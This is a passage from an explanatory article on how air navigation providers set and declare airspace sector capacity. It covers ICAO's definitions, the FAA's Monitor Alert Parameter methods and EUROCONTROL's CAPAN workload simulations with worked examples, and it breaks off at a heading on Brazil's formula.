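# Declared sector capacity and air traffic flow management

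## How sectors, controllers and traffic limits work

Air traffic flow management adjusts flights' departure times and routes so that no part of the air traffic control system receives more aircraft than its staff can handle. It is separate from air traffic control itself, in which controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute. Flow managers work hours or days ahead, mostly on flights that have not yet left the gate. They rely on declared capacity, which is the amount of traffic that an air navigation service provider (the body that runs air traffic control in a country or region) states it can handle in a piece of airspace or at an airport.

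Providers divide the airspace they control into sectors, which are blocks with side boundaries, a floor and a ceiling. One team, usually of one or two controllers, handles the traffic in each sector. In a team of two, one typically talks to the pilots while the other plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. A long flight crosses many sectors, and its crew changes radio frequency as it passes from one team to the next. At night a control centre may combine several sectors, then split them again as the morning traffic builds.

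### Why controllers run out of time before the airspace runs out of room

A controller starts working on a flight before it enters the sector. The controller accepts a handoff from the previous sector, decides how the flight will fit among the others, answers the crew's first call and identifies the aircraft on the display. While the flight is in the sector, the controller may clear it to climb or descend, turn it away from another aircraft, or hold it if there is a problem ahead. The controller then hands the flight off to the next team. Throughout this work, the controller keeps scanning all the traffic for conflicts.

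Controllers do some tasks, such as handoffs, once per flight. They also have to watch for conflicts between pairs of aircraft. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Most pairs never come near each other, but the controller has to know which ones will, so the workload can grow faster than the number of aircraft.

Physical space is rarely the tightest limit on how many aircraft a sector can handle. Controllers using radar away from airports commonly keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. At that spacing, a square sector 60 nautical miles on a side could in principle hold a grid of 144 aircraft at a single altitude, though nobody could fly or control such a grid because real traffic converges, crosses and changes height. By contrast, one simple method from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which allots 36 seconds of a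 controller's time to each flight, sets a maximum of 18 aircraft for an entire sector.

That method appears in *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026), a draft handbook from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards. ICAO treats controller workload as the main factor in capacity when traffic is dense or complex. Providers often set the limit at the traffic level where measured tasks fill 70 to 80% of a controller's time, leaving the rest for unexpected events and mental work that can't be timed.

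In some places, space runs out before controllers reach their workload limit. Over oceans, controllers have traditionally had poorer information about aircraft positions, so the required distances between aircraft are much larger, and better surveillance or communication lets more aircraft in. Space also limits runways, where the arrival rate is the speed of landing aircraft divided by the distance between them. Aircraft crossing the threshold at 140 knots with 4 nautical miles between them land at 35 an hour. Because these limits come from infrastructure more than from workload, ICAO considers airport capacity easier to calculate than sector capacity.

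### Declared, strategic and operational capacity

Annex 11 to the ICAO convention, which contains the international standards for air traffic services, defines declared capacity as a measure of the ability of the control system, or any of its subsystems or working positions, to serve aircraft during normal activities. Providers express it as the number of aircraft entering a given portion of airspace in a given period. When setting it, they must account for the weather, the control unit's configuration, the staff and equipment available, and anything else that affects the workload of the controller responsible.

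Declared capacity uses an aircraft count as a rough proxy for controller workload. Forty flights in an hour may be easy to handle if they follow one another along parallel routes at steady altitudes, but may be harder if they cross while climbing and descending.

The definition also runs two questions together. "Normal activities" suggests a standing figure, whereas weather and available staff change from one shift to the next. An expert panel of ICAO has proposed splitting them:

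- Strategic capacity is the number of aircraft that a control unit can serve in a given period under normal conditions. The responsible authority sets it by season or by year and revises it when something lasting changes, such as a new runway, a new automation system or a new separation standard.
- Operational capacity is the value for a particular time. It starts from the strategic figure, and the unit recalculates it as staffing, weather and equipment change.

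The division of responsibility comes from the *ATFM Policy Review* (2026) by IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. IFATCA also wants working controllers to help determine the values and to have a way to report when they felt overloaded.

The term "declared capacity" has no settled meaning. ICAO's regional guidance treats "declared" and "strategic" capacity as equivalent, but the performance indicators in its global plan use "declared" for the values in force during planning before the day of operations, and "planned", "expected" and "actual" capacity for other stages. Some providers prefer not to declare a standing figure and set capacity each day from current conditions, which leaves them without a baseline for measuring how much capacity they lost to a storm or a staff shortage.

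### Entry counts and occupancy counts

Traffic managers count aircraft against these limits in two ways. An entry count is the number of aircraft entering a sector in a period, normally an hour. An occupancy count is the number inside it at one moment or during one minute. A simple relation, known in queueing theory as Little's law, links the two:

N = F × T

Here N is the average number of aircraft present, F is the rate at which they enter and T is the average time each one stays. If a sector can hold 12 aircraft and each takes 12 minutes to cross, it can accept one aircraft a minute, or 60 an hour. If crossings lengthen to 15 minutes, perhaps because pilots are steering around storms, the same entry rate puts an average of 15 aircraft in the sector. To get back to 12, the flow manager would have to cut the entry rate to 48 an hour.

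The formula uses averages, and an hourly entry count can hide a dangerous peak. Suppose 30 of the 60 flights arrive in the first quarter of an hour, or two a minute. If each takes 12 minutes to cross, about 24 aircraft are in the sector by the twelfth minute, twice the intended load, though the hourly count is still 60. An occupancy count shows this peak because it measures how many aircraft are in the sector at once.

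Occupancy is also an incomplete measure of workload in small sectors. If each flight takes four minutes to cross, 60 entries an hour mean only four aircraft in the sector at a time, but the controller still accepts one flight and hands over another every minute.

Providers may therefore use entry and occupancy counts together. Occupancy counts let them accept more flights than the hourly entry limit when the flights are well spread out, as ICAO notes, but only if the flow management system receives accurate and frequent updates on where aircraft are and when they will arrive.

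### What traffic managers can do when demand is too high

One remedy is to add capacity. A centre can split a busy sector in two and assign a second team, or redraw boundaries to spread the load more evenly. CANSO's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026), a reference from the providers' trade association, lists such capacity solutions separately from measures that act on the traffic. Splitting a sector requires qualified controllers who are on shift and free. Each further split also helps less, because every new boundary adds handoffs and coordination and leaves each team less room to turn aircraft.

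When more sectors are not available, or not enough, flow managers change the traffic by delaying flights, spacing them out or rerouting them. The main measures, most of which IFATCA describes in its review, are these:

| Measure | What it does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Miles-in-trail or minutes-in-trail | Sets a minimum gap between successive aircraft at a boundary | A heavy flow towards one airport |
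| Minimum departure interval | Sets a minimum gap between take-offs from one airport | A short overload in a departure sector |
| Fix balancing | Moves flights to a different arrival or departure point | Uneven load between neighbouring sectors |
| Rerouting | Sends flights around the affected airspace | Storms or closed airspace |
| Ground delay program | Assigns later take-off times to flights bound for one airport | Demand above the airport's arrival rate |
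| Airspace flow program | Assigns take-off times to flights through one area | Severe weather, heavy traffic or low staffing |
| Ground stop | Keeps certain flights on the ground | Sudden trouble, after other measures have failed |

In Europe, a "regulation" is a cap on the rate at which flights may enter a piece of airspace or an airport. It works much like the two programs in the table, and all three give flights a controlled take-off time.

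The measures differ in who does the extra work. Miles-in-trail restrictions add work for upstream controllers, who must slow or turn aircraft to create the gaps and may become overloaded themselves. Delaying a flight at the gate adds little work for any radar controller.

Flow managers prefer to make flights wait on the ground. An aircraft circling in a holding pattern occupies airspace and needs a controller's attention, which is already scarce. It also has limited fuel, so the crew must divert if the wait is too long. A parked aircraft can wait with its engines off and no risk of collision in the air.

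Flow measures can save a lot of fuel. In ICAO's *Outcomes from ATFM & A-CDM/SG/16* (2026), a paper on regional progress in Asia and the Pacific, India reported that its 513 flow measures in 2025 reduced airborne delay by 248,470 minutes and saved 15,650 tonnes of fuel, or about 63 kilograms per minute of delay avoided. The saving is an estimate, since nobody can observe the same year without the measures, and it does not count the time flights spent waiting on the ground instead.

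Ground waiting has a weakness too, because managers must order it early, based on a forecast. If a storm clears sooner than expected, the flights are still hundreds of miles away and the landing times go unused. Ground waiting also works only if flights take off at their assigned times. In India, the share of flights that complied with their controlled take-off times rose from 77% in 2023 to 97% in 2025. A wider group of Asia-Pacific providers, with compliance rates of 71% and 60% in two groups of departure airports, has set an initial target of 80%.

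### Who decides

Flow managers decide how much traffic reaches the controller, and both the United States and Europe split that decision between local staff and a central unit. Separating aircraft remains the controller's responsibility, even when a flow measure is in force.

In the United States, traffic management units at the FAA's control centers and larger approach facilities watch the load on their sectors and arrange local measures such as miles-in-trail spacing. The FAA's national command center in Virginia coordinates measures that affect several facilities and runs the ground delay and airspace flow programs. For each program, it specifies the airport or area, the hours, the flights covered and the hourly rate, and software then calculates each flight's departure time.

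European control centres have desks called flow management positions, which link them to the Network Manager. This unit of EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, coordinates flow management across the continent. Local staff compare expected traffic with their sectors' limits. If demand is too high, they request a regulation and specify a location, a time window, the flights concerned and a maximum entry rate. The Network Manager activates the regulation after coordination, and its software assigns the take-off times.

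The central role exists because local fixes affect other sectors. *Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during storms over Central Europe, flow positions in Munich, Vienna and Zurich may each restrict traffic to protect their own sectors and push flights into one another's. In simulations of busy summer days from 2023, such interactions could reduce the effect of a set of regulations by up to half of its potential.

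Countries can also manage traffic flow without a central unit. In the Asia-Pacific region, separate national units exchange plans and take-off times with each other.

### ICAO's plan to make flow management mandatory

International rules currently require states to provide flow management only where traffic sometimes exceeds declared capacity, or where they expect it to. ICAO is preparing to remove that condition. *ATFM New Provisions* (El Khoury, 2026) explains that new standards in Annex 11 would require states, alone or jointly, to arrange flow management for all controlled airspace and for the airports they designate. States would also have to set up flow management units, designate a flow management position for each control unit, and determine and declare both strategic and operational capacity. Taylor (2026), who sits on the panel that drafted the text, describes the aim in *Report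 of the Air Traffic Management Operations Panel (ATMOPSP)* as a service provided "everywhere and always".

These standards are not yet in force. The panel approved its proposal in April 2023. ICAO sent it to states and international organisations in September 2025 and received about 70 replies. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission scheduled its final review for June 2026. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *Air Traffic Flow Management Could Become a Mandatory Supporting Service* (2026) described the amendments as proposals, with November 2030 as the target date. A different amendment to Annex 11 becomes applicable on 26 November 2026, but it arises from work on data-link references and navigation definitions, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 55 to Annex 11* (2026).

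The target date has slipped twice. In 2021 ICAO planned for the flow management rules to apply from November 2026, but by early 2025 the proposed date was November 2028 (IFATCA, 2025). Many states are still far from ready. In its 2026 review of the Asia-Pacific region, ICAO rated only six administrations as having robust flow management, among them Australia, China and Singapore.

ATC News' *Upcoming air traffic reforms will reduce delays, emissions* (2026), which carries ICAO's announcement of a meeting in Montréal that October, lists accurate measurement of capacity in every region and at every airport as a top priority. There is no universal formula, and ICAO leaves the choice of method to national and local authorities, whose methods range from simple observation to elaborate mathematical models. In its regional guidance, ICAO asks them to consider how neighbouring states calculate capacity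 for the same traffic flows.

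## Setting the aircraft-count alert for a United States sector

In the United States, the FAA gives each sector a Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), an occupancy count. The agency's Traffic Flow Management System forecasts how many aircraft will be inside the sector during each coming minute and warns traffic managers when the forecast exceeds the MAP value. From 1995 until early 2019, the FAA calculated these values from the average time flights spent in the sector. It now calculates them from estimates of how much work the traffic creates.

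### The 36-second rule

The older method assumes that each flight takes 36 seconds of a controller's time. If flights stay in the sector for an average of T seconds, the controller can keep up with T ÷ 36 of them at once:

MAP = T ÷ 36, up to a maximum of 18

A six-minute crossing lasts 360 seconds, so the value is 10. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the order then in force, listed the rounded results:

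| Average flight time in sector (minutes) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP value (aircraft) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

There are two accounts of where the 36 seconds came from. Vern Payne, who answered questions about the FAA's methods at a workshop recorded in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), said observers had sat behind controllers with stopwatches. ICAO's regional guidance instead derives the figure from an assumption that a sector runs best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, since 900 seconds divided by 25 is 36.

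Below the cap, the rule implies an entry rate of one flight every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour, for every sector. A longer crossing raises the number of aircraft inside the sector but not the entry rate. Once the cap applies, the implied rate falls as crossing time increases. For a sector with a 20-minute crossing, the formula alone would give a value of 33, but the cap limits it to 18, which implies 54 entries an hour.

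Control centers calculated the average flight time from traffic between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on five consecutive weekdays. They could then raise or lower the baseline value by up to three aircraft. A larger change required agreement from both the center's traffic management unit and representatives of the controllers who worked the sector. The unit had to record the reasons for any change.

### Four kinds of controller work

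Controllers do hand-off work only once per flight, so it takes up a smaller share of each minute when flights stay in the sector longer. No other major kind of work shrinks in this way, so Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, treat the old rule as a measure of hand-off work alone. Their model, developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with FAA funding, adds the controller's other work.

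The model expresses workload as G, the fraction of the controller team's time that tasks occupy when N aircraft are in the sector. In simplified form:

G = G_b + N × (τ_r ÷ P) + N × (τ_t ÷ T) + B × (N² ÷ Q)

The four terms stand for four kinds of work:

- Background work (G_b) stays constant whatever the traffic.
- Recurring work includes monitoring aircraft and steering them with heading instructions. Each aircraft needs τ_r seconds of attention in every period P, which the model sets at 600 seconds.
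- Hand-off work takes τ_t seconds per flight, spread over the average crossing time T.
- Conflict work consists of keeping aircraft from coming too close to each other. It grows with the square of the traffic and shrinks as the sector's volume Q increases. B combines the required separation distances with the ground that aircraft close while the controller resolves a conflict.

The sector reaches capacity at the value of N that raises G to a safe limit. Conflicts dominate in small, crowded sectors, while recurring work sets the limit in very large ones. The old formula accounted for neither, so it overstated capacity at both extremes. The cap of 18 guarded against this in large sectors, but small ones had only manual adjustment. Welch and colleagues concluded from the fitted model that MAP settings consistently overstated the safe capacity of densely used sectors smaller than about 8,000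 cubic nautical miles, but they did not check this against records of overloaded controllers.

The team estimated the service times from traffic counts. It recorded the peak number of aircraft in each sector on the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of the 20 control centers in the continental United States, a total of 9,170 sector-days. The team then searched for the service times that placed the model's capacities along the upper edge of those peaks, with about 95% of the peaks at or below capacity. The best fit had 14 seconds of hand-off work per flight and 9 seconds of recurring work per aircraft every ten minutes. With these times, the model gave an average sector capacity of 17.8 aircraft.

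Most of the data provides little information about capacity because most sectors were never full. Analysis of peak counts indicated that only about 10% of sectors ever operated at the old rule's limit, mostly near busy terminal airspace and with skilled controllers. In many of the others, traffic stayed low because few airlines wanted to fly there at the time. Traffic managers had also been using MAP values to restrain traffic, so the old rule had influenced the peak counts that the team used to test it.

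### A second fit with a different diagnosis

Another weakness of the 2013 model, which its developers pointed out, was that very different mixes of work fitted the counts almost equally well. In one comparison of near-best solutions, average capacity changed by only 2%, but conflict work fell by 34% and hand-off work rose by 24%.

Welch (2015) fitted a revised version of the model to the same data in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*. He added recurring work for climbing and descending aircraft, because controllers check on them and talk to them more often. He also changed the fitting procedure and set the safe limit at 80% of the controller team's time, a figure from earlier observations of controllers handling simulated traffic. Estimated hand-off work fell from 14 seconds per flight to 3.2, and estimated recurring work rose from 9 seconds to 17. In 2013, the research team had described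 hand-offs as the main work in most sectors, but in the new fit, recurring work took about eight times as long as hand-offs in an average sector with 17 aircraft in level flight. Average capacity hardly changed, at 17.5 aircraft.

The revised figures can be applied to a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, the most common size, with an average crossing time of 872 seconds and half its flights changing altitude by more than 2,000 feet:

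| Share of controller time | 17 aircraft | 18 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-offs | 6% | 7% |
| Recurring work | 59% | 62% |
| Conflicts | 13% | 15% |
| Total | 78% | 84% |

The eighteenth aircraft takes the total past 80%, so the capacity is 17. If all flights were level, the same sector could take 19. The old rule would give 18 in both cases.

To compare the models on equal terms, Welch also fitted an improved version of the old rule to the same counts under the same 95% condition. That version missed the observed peaks by an average of 6.8 aircraft, and the full model missed them by 5.9. Much of both errors reflects sectors that were short of traffic, but adding sector volume and altitude changes still reduced the average error by only about one aircraft.

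The capacities reflect short bursts of traffic. At the New York center on 1 July 2007, few peaks above 13 aircraft lasted longer than two minutes. A team can put off housekeeping tasks for that long, so a count it can handle for two minutes may be too high to sustain for half an hour. Welch therefore describes the figures as what an experienced team could manage in favourable conditions.

The choice between the two fits matters most for automation. Automating hand-offs would free a lot of capacity if they take 14 seconds, but very little if they take 3.2 seconds. In the second case, tools that help with monitoring and spacing would be more useful.

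### How managers in Miami corrected the rule

FAA staff tested the old rule in another way, by comparing its results with the values that one center actually used. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, a 2016 conference paper, traced 779,095 flights through 42 sectors of the Miami center over five months of 2015. For one week in October, five of the sectors compared as follows:

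| Miami sector | Average flight time (minutes) | MAP under the formula | MAP in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 14 |
| 19 | 16.0 | 18 | 18 |
| 43 | 24.6 | 18 | 19 |
| 46 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 15 |

In sector 3, the center had cut the value by eight. The average flight there lasted 15.5 minutes but the median only 10.4, because a minority of very long flights pulled the average up. Flights in sector 46 were short and similar in duration, and the center had raised its value by more than four. Hanson and colleagues took the spread of flight times as a sign of complexity, because a mixture of long and short crossings is harder to manage than a steady stream. They had no record of the managers' reasons for the changes.

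The formula's result also depended on choices that the FAA's order left open. Across seven ordinary weeks in October and November, the choice of week changed a sector's calculated value by 1.9 aircraft on average and by as much as 4.6. Leaving out flights that spent less than a minute in the sector raised one value by 3.3. Either choice could change the value by more than the three aircraft by which centers could adjust it without special agreement.

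Even so, the paper did not call for a new formula. Local managers seemed to have made the necessary corrections already, so it recommended that the FAA weigh costs against benefits before investing in a replacement. The paper identified a more pressing problem in day-to-day use. Traffic managers reported that when conditions changed, staff often worked to a lower limit without entering it in the system, which made the automatic alerts irrelevant.

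### The workload method adopted in 2019

The FAA replaced the formula, announcing the change in a November 2018 notice, *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*, and amending its standing order on 28 February 2019. The FAA gave three reasons: average flight time did not reflect the workload and complexity of a particular sector, it did not capture changes in them over the years, and the old method covered only single sectors, although centers often run several as one.

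The FAA developed the replacement with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. According to the National Academies, MITRE was already building a task-based model of sector capacity in the early 2000s. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes the field and laboratory evaluations used to check which tasks that model covered and to calibrate its values.

The FAA's current order contains no formula, but ICAO sets out the steps in its regional guidance:

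1. Analysts list the controller's tasks and estimate how long each takes. The categories are entry, exit, arrivals and departures without radar, altitude changes, scanning, coordination, keeping aircraft separated, and delaying or rerouting them.
2. They add up the task times for every 15-minute window in the day, starting a new window each minute.
3. They set the workload threshold at 90% of the window, or 810 of 900 seconds.
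4. They classify the traffic in each window as cruise, transition (climbing or descending), delay, or a combination, and note whether the work of separating aircraft is low or high.
5. For each type of traffic, they set an alert value from the highest count observed. Simpler traffic gets a higher value.
6. They weight each value by how often that type occurs, add the results and round the total.

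ICAO does not explain how the fifth step uses the 810-second threshold. Presumably, the alert value is the highest aircraft count at which the work stayed within the threshold.

The guidance includes a worked example for one sector. The products below are recalculated from its alert values and frequencies:

| Type of traffic | Separation work | Alert value | Frequency | Value × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
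| Transition | Low | 19 | 41.0% | 7.79 |
| Cruise | Low | 22 | 32.4% | 7.13 |
| Delay and transition | Low | 21 | 12.8% | 2.69 |
| Delay | Low | 18 | 5.6% | 1.01 |
| Transition | High | 18 | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| Delay | High | 17 | 1.4% | 0.24 |
| Cruise | High | 19 | 0.8% | 0.15 |
| Delay and transition | High | 17 | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 99.7% | 20.0 |

The MAP value is 20, two above the old cap. The second row of the guidance has a misprint, 8.13 instead of 7.13, which would make the column add up to almost 21.

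The alert stays at the average of 20, even though about 54% of the time this sector has a type of traffic whose own alert value is 17, 18 or 19. During simple cruise traffic, the alert comes two aircraft early. Analysts using the new method account for complexity when they set the alert value, but the value then stays fixed, whereas measures known as dynamic density are meant to change with the traffic from hour to hour.

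The 90% threshold is well above the 70 to 80% that providers commonly use. Payne told the ICAO workshop that automation in the United States relieves controllers of much of the coordination, leaving them more time to separate aircraft. But the percentages are not strictly comparable, because the American task list includes scanning, while some other methods leave general monitoring in the untimed reserve.

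Payne also said that the model uses 365 days of data, while the old rule needed only five, and that the FAA calculates a value for each common combination of sectors. Local experts can still adjust the result. The eight task categories are a simplification. In *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce*, a MITRE study for separate modelling work, Hall, Grigg and colleagues (2025) identified 368 tasks for the radar controller and the associate who assists.

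### What happens after an alert

A MAP value is the aircraft count at which traffic managers should look closely at a sector, but reaching it does not bar another aircraft from entering. The FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, the section of the current order that governs the system, calls the number a "trigger value" for warning staff that efficiency may suffer. In the 2007 data, Welch found that peak counts reached or passed a slightly stricter version of the old table on about 12% of sector-days.

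Traffic management units must set the system to look at least one hour ahead, and the FAA recommends 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The system issues alerts for 15-minute blocks. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) criticises it for flagging a whole block when the aircraft count exceeds the alert value in only one minute. The unit therefore has to judge how serious the overload is and how long it will last. In 2014, the FAA advised managers to act about an hour before an overload and to save traffic restrictions mainly for overloads of more than five minutes.

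Alerts are red or yellow. Hanson and colleagues describe yellow as traffic close to the MAP value and red as traffic above it, whereas Gilbo and colleagues write that the colour depends on whether the flights are active or proposed. For every red alert, the unit must tell the staff responsible for the sector what to expect and what it recommends. For a yellow alert, it must do so only if its analysis shows that abnormal operations will reduce the sector's efficiency.

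The supervisor usually responds without changing the traffic, and may accept a short peak, split the sector or assign another controller to it. If those steps are not enough, the center can ask for flow measures.

The unit can also change the MAP value temporarily, for example during thunderstorms, turbulence or navigation aid failures, and must report the change to the FAA's national command center. In 2014, the FAA did not let units temporarily raise the value above the baseline or its documented adjustment. The current order has no such limit and allows for conditions that improve a sector's ability to handle traffic. A lasting change to the baseline still requires written reasons and the agreement of the traffic management unit and the controllers' area.

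For each red alert, the unit logs the time, its analysis, when it told the sector's staff, any action it planned, and how the sector was staffed and combined with others. It must also record any periods when it suspended alerts. The FAA requires units to keep these logs for 45 days, up from 15 in 2014. Afterwards, staff review minute-by-minute counts to judge how the decision to act or not affected the sector and the airlines.

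These records make it hard to work out how much delay MAP values cause. Hanson and colleagues found in 2016 that the FAA's delay database assigned delays to whole centers rather than individual sectors, and that the agency did not archive the forecasts managers had acted on. The flight tracks show only the traffic that remained after managers had intervened.

When the same sector sets off alerts at the same time each day, or routinely needs flow measures, the center must study the cause. It may recommend changing sector boundaries, spreading traffic over other routes or changing airline operations. If it cannot carry out the remedy, perhaps because it lacks equipment or a neighboring center objects, it sends the problem to the regional service area office with a study of what it has tried. That office must draw up an action plan and send a draft to the manager of the national command center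 within 60 days of receiving the study.

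## Calculating and declaring capacity for a European sector

In Europe, each country or provider chooses how to calculate the capacity of its own sectors, whereas the FAA sets its alert values by one national method. EUROCONTROL offers its member states a common method, CAPAN (ATC Capacity Analysis), free of charge. Analysts simulate a day's traffic, add up the time controllers would spend handling it, and find the number of flights an hour at which that time reaches 42 minutes. The provider then decides what capacity to declare, which may be higher or lower than the simulated one.

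### Turning flights into minutes of work

A CAPAN study takes a long time because working controllers check it at every stage. Russo's *CAPAN Methodology* describes a team of two simulation experts and at least two active controllers from each control unit. The experts first observe the unit at work and build a prototype. The controllers then correct its flight paths, procedures and task times, and later review the preliminary results.

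The simulation itself has four steps:

1. Analysts select a traffic sample, generally covering 24 hours. The Network Manager's archive holds three versions of each day: the latest flight plans, the plans as changed by flow restrictions, and the flights as flown. The choice matters because restrictions based on the old capacity value have already shaped the second and third versions.
2. A simulator flies each aircraft through the sectors, using standard performance figures for its type. The team can adjust these to local procedures and airline practice.
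3. Events such as entering a sector or starting a descent trigger controller tasks, each with a fixed time in seconds. The tasks fall into five categories: managing flight data, searching for conflicts, coordinating with other sectors, routine radio calls and radar work.
4. The software adds up the task times for each controller, normally over an hour.

In slides for an ICAO seminar, Zenner (2025) listed the tasks that one flight generated in one sector. The executive controller is the team member who talks to the crew. A flight progress strip is the controllers' record of a flight.

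| Task | Executive controller (seconds) | Planning controller (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the flight progress strip | 0 | 7 |
| Search for conflicts before accepting the flight | 5 | 8 |
| Monitor the advance message about the flight | 0 | 4 |
| Take over the flight from the previous sector | 3 | 0 |
| Answer the crew's first call | 10 | 4 |
| Give the crew a new clearance | 16 | 3 |
| Hear the crew report reaching its level | 6 | 3 |
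| Exchange last messages with the crew | 10 | 5 |
| Offer the flight to the next sector | 3 | 0 |
| Remove the strip | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 36 |

The list includes no work to resolve conflicts. If every flight were like this one, the executive controller would reach 42 minutes of work at about 47 flights an hour, or at fewer if any of them conflicted.

A single simulated day could be unusually easy or hard by chance, since two flights that cross a minute apart might have crossed ten minutes apart on another day. Analysts therefore normally run the simulation 25 times, varying the entry times and aircraft performance, and average the results. If traffic in the sector is too light to show how controllers would cope under pressure, the analysts add copies of existing flights in proportion to the original traffic.

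ICAO notes that such simulations are often criticized for measuring the tasks imposed on controllers but leaving out the controllers' judgment, experience and way of thinking. The working controllers on the team are meant to make up for this.

### What the 70% threshold leaves out

In CAPAN, a controller position is full when timed tasks take up 70% of the hour. The other 18 minutes are for things that no single event triggers, such as general monitoring of the radar display and time to recover. EUROCONTROL divides the range into five bands:

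| Share of the hour | Recorded work (minutes) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 42 or more | Overload |
| 54–69% | 32–41 | Heavy load |
| 30–53% | 18–31 | Medium load |
| 18–29% | 11–17 | Light load |
| 0–17% | 0–10 | Very light load |

EUROCONTROL set the 70% threshold during the first CAPAN studies, while it was fine-tuning the rules that turn events into tasks. Alongside these studies, it ran several real-time simulations in which people controlled simulated traffic. The threshold therefore depends on CAPAN's task list, which leaves out general monitoring. The FAA, by contrast, measures the time spent scanning and uses a 90% threshold.

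The word "overload" has another meaning in daily operations. The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the Network Manager's handbook for flow management, defines an overload as a controller's report of having had to handle more traffic than they considered safe. A controller could report an overload after 35 minutes of timed work, or do 45 minutes without reporting one.

### From workload to flights per hour

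Each simulated hour gives the number of flights that entered the sector and the percentage of the hour that a controller spent on tasks. Analysts plot these pairs and fit a curve to them by regression. The sector's capacity is the number of flights at which the curve reaches 70%.

Zenner showed the curve for the executive controller of a sector called CJL, from 20 runs of a day with 510 flights:

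W = 1.1526 × F + 0.0163 × F²

W is the workload as a percentage of the hour and F is the number of flights entering in that hour. At 20 flights, the workload is about 30%. At 39 it is just under 70%, and at 40 it is 72%, so the capacity is 39. Because of the squared term, each extra flight adds more work than the one before. The tenth adds about 53 seconds and the thirty-ninth about 87. With a threshold of 80%, the same curve would give a capacity of 43.

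The curve averages the easy and difficult hours of a day, so a capacity value that suits average traffic will be too high for the hardest hours. If the sector was lightly loaded all day, the points lie almost on a straight line, and analysts may overestimate capacity because the simulation never reached the conditions in which workload rises steeply.

### Simulated and declared values at Maastricht

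*Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) shows the effect of this averaging at the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. The study's CAPAN data cover 14 of the centre's sectors and are based on the traffic of 4 July 2001.

At the time, CAPAN analysts calculated capacity with both the regression and a peak-hour method, in which they found the hour with the most work and added or removed flights until the work reached 70%. The regression usually gave the higher value because the peak hour was usually also the most complex.

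Flynn and colleagues argued that controllers must be pessimistic about the traffic they will get because they are responsible for safety. They tried two ways of building this pessimism into the regression. The first discarded every point below the fitted curve, which removed the easier-than-average hours, and fitted a new curve to the rest. The second kept only the three lowest traffic counts that had produced each level of workload. Because the second method could depend on very rare cases, they also averaged the two results.

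They had declared values for 12 of the sectors. All figures are flights per hour:

| Sector | Ordinary regression | Average of cautious regressions | Peak-hour method | Declared | Peak-hour minus declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDYCOHI | 49 | 44 | 42 | 33 | +9 |
| EBMALNL | 51 | 46 | 45 | 40 | +5 |
| EDYEEHI | 48 | 43 | 45 | 40 | +5 |
| EHDELMD | 46 | 42 | 43 | 40 | +3 |
| EDYSOLO | 45 | 43 | 46 | 44 | +2 |
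| EDYCOLO | 44 | 41 | 38 | 37 | +1 |
| EHDELHI | 44 | 42 | 39 | 38 | +1 |
| EDYYRHR | 45 | 41 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| EDYYMNS | 51 | 45 | 44 | 45 | −1 |
| EDYHALO | 46 | 42 | 42 | 44 | −2 |
| EBMAWS2 | 49 | 49 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| EBMAWSL | 50 | 46 | 45 | 50 | −5 |

The ordinary regression had a mean absolute error of 5.3 flights an hour against the declared values. Averaging the cautious regressions cut this to 3.5, but the existing peak-hour method was already closer, at 3.1. The cautious methods also gave worse estimates for some sectors. For EBMAWSL, the ordinary regression matched the declared value of 50, while the cautious average was 46.

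Flynn and colleagues counted a result as more accurate if it was closer to the declared value. That test treats the declared value as the true capacity, although the provider decides what to declare. In the Maastricht figures, the provider declared fewer flights than the peak-hour method gave in seven sectors, more in four and the same number in one, so it did not simply copy the simulation or subtract a standard margin from it.

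The study does not explain the individual differences. EDYCOHI, simulated at 42 and declared at 33, may have had difficulties that did not appear on the one July day studied, or the provider may have been especially cautious. In EBMAWS2, simulated at 47 and declared at 50, controllers may have found the traffic easier than expected from the task times. Judging whether the simulated or declared figure was better would require records of how controllers coped at those levels.

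Some of the gap may also come from the calculation. An earlier CAPAN report gave EDYCOHI a regression value of 42, but Flynn and colleagues got 49 when they fitted a curve to data supplied by the CAPAN team. They noted the difference but did not explain it. The two calculations agreed exactly for ten of the 14 sectors.

They also tested a shortcut that needs far less preparation than a full simulation. It reduces an hour's work to a few counts:

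Work in seconds = 43 × flights + 70 × crossing conflicts + 10 × other conflicts + 15 × level changes

For example, 40 flights, 8 crossing conflicts and 20 level changes take a total of 2,580 seconds, or 43 minutes, which is just over the threshold. For EDYCOHI, the shortcut with ordinary regression gave a capacity of 54, far above the declared 33. Flynn and colleagues concluded that standard task times did not suit every sector, and proposed grouping sectors by complexity and estimating separate times for each group.

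### Brazil's formula

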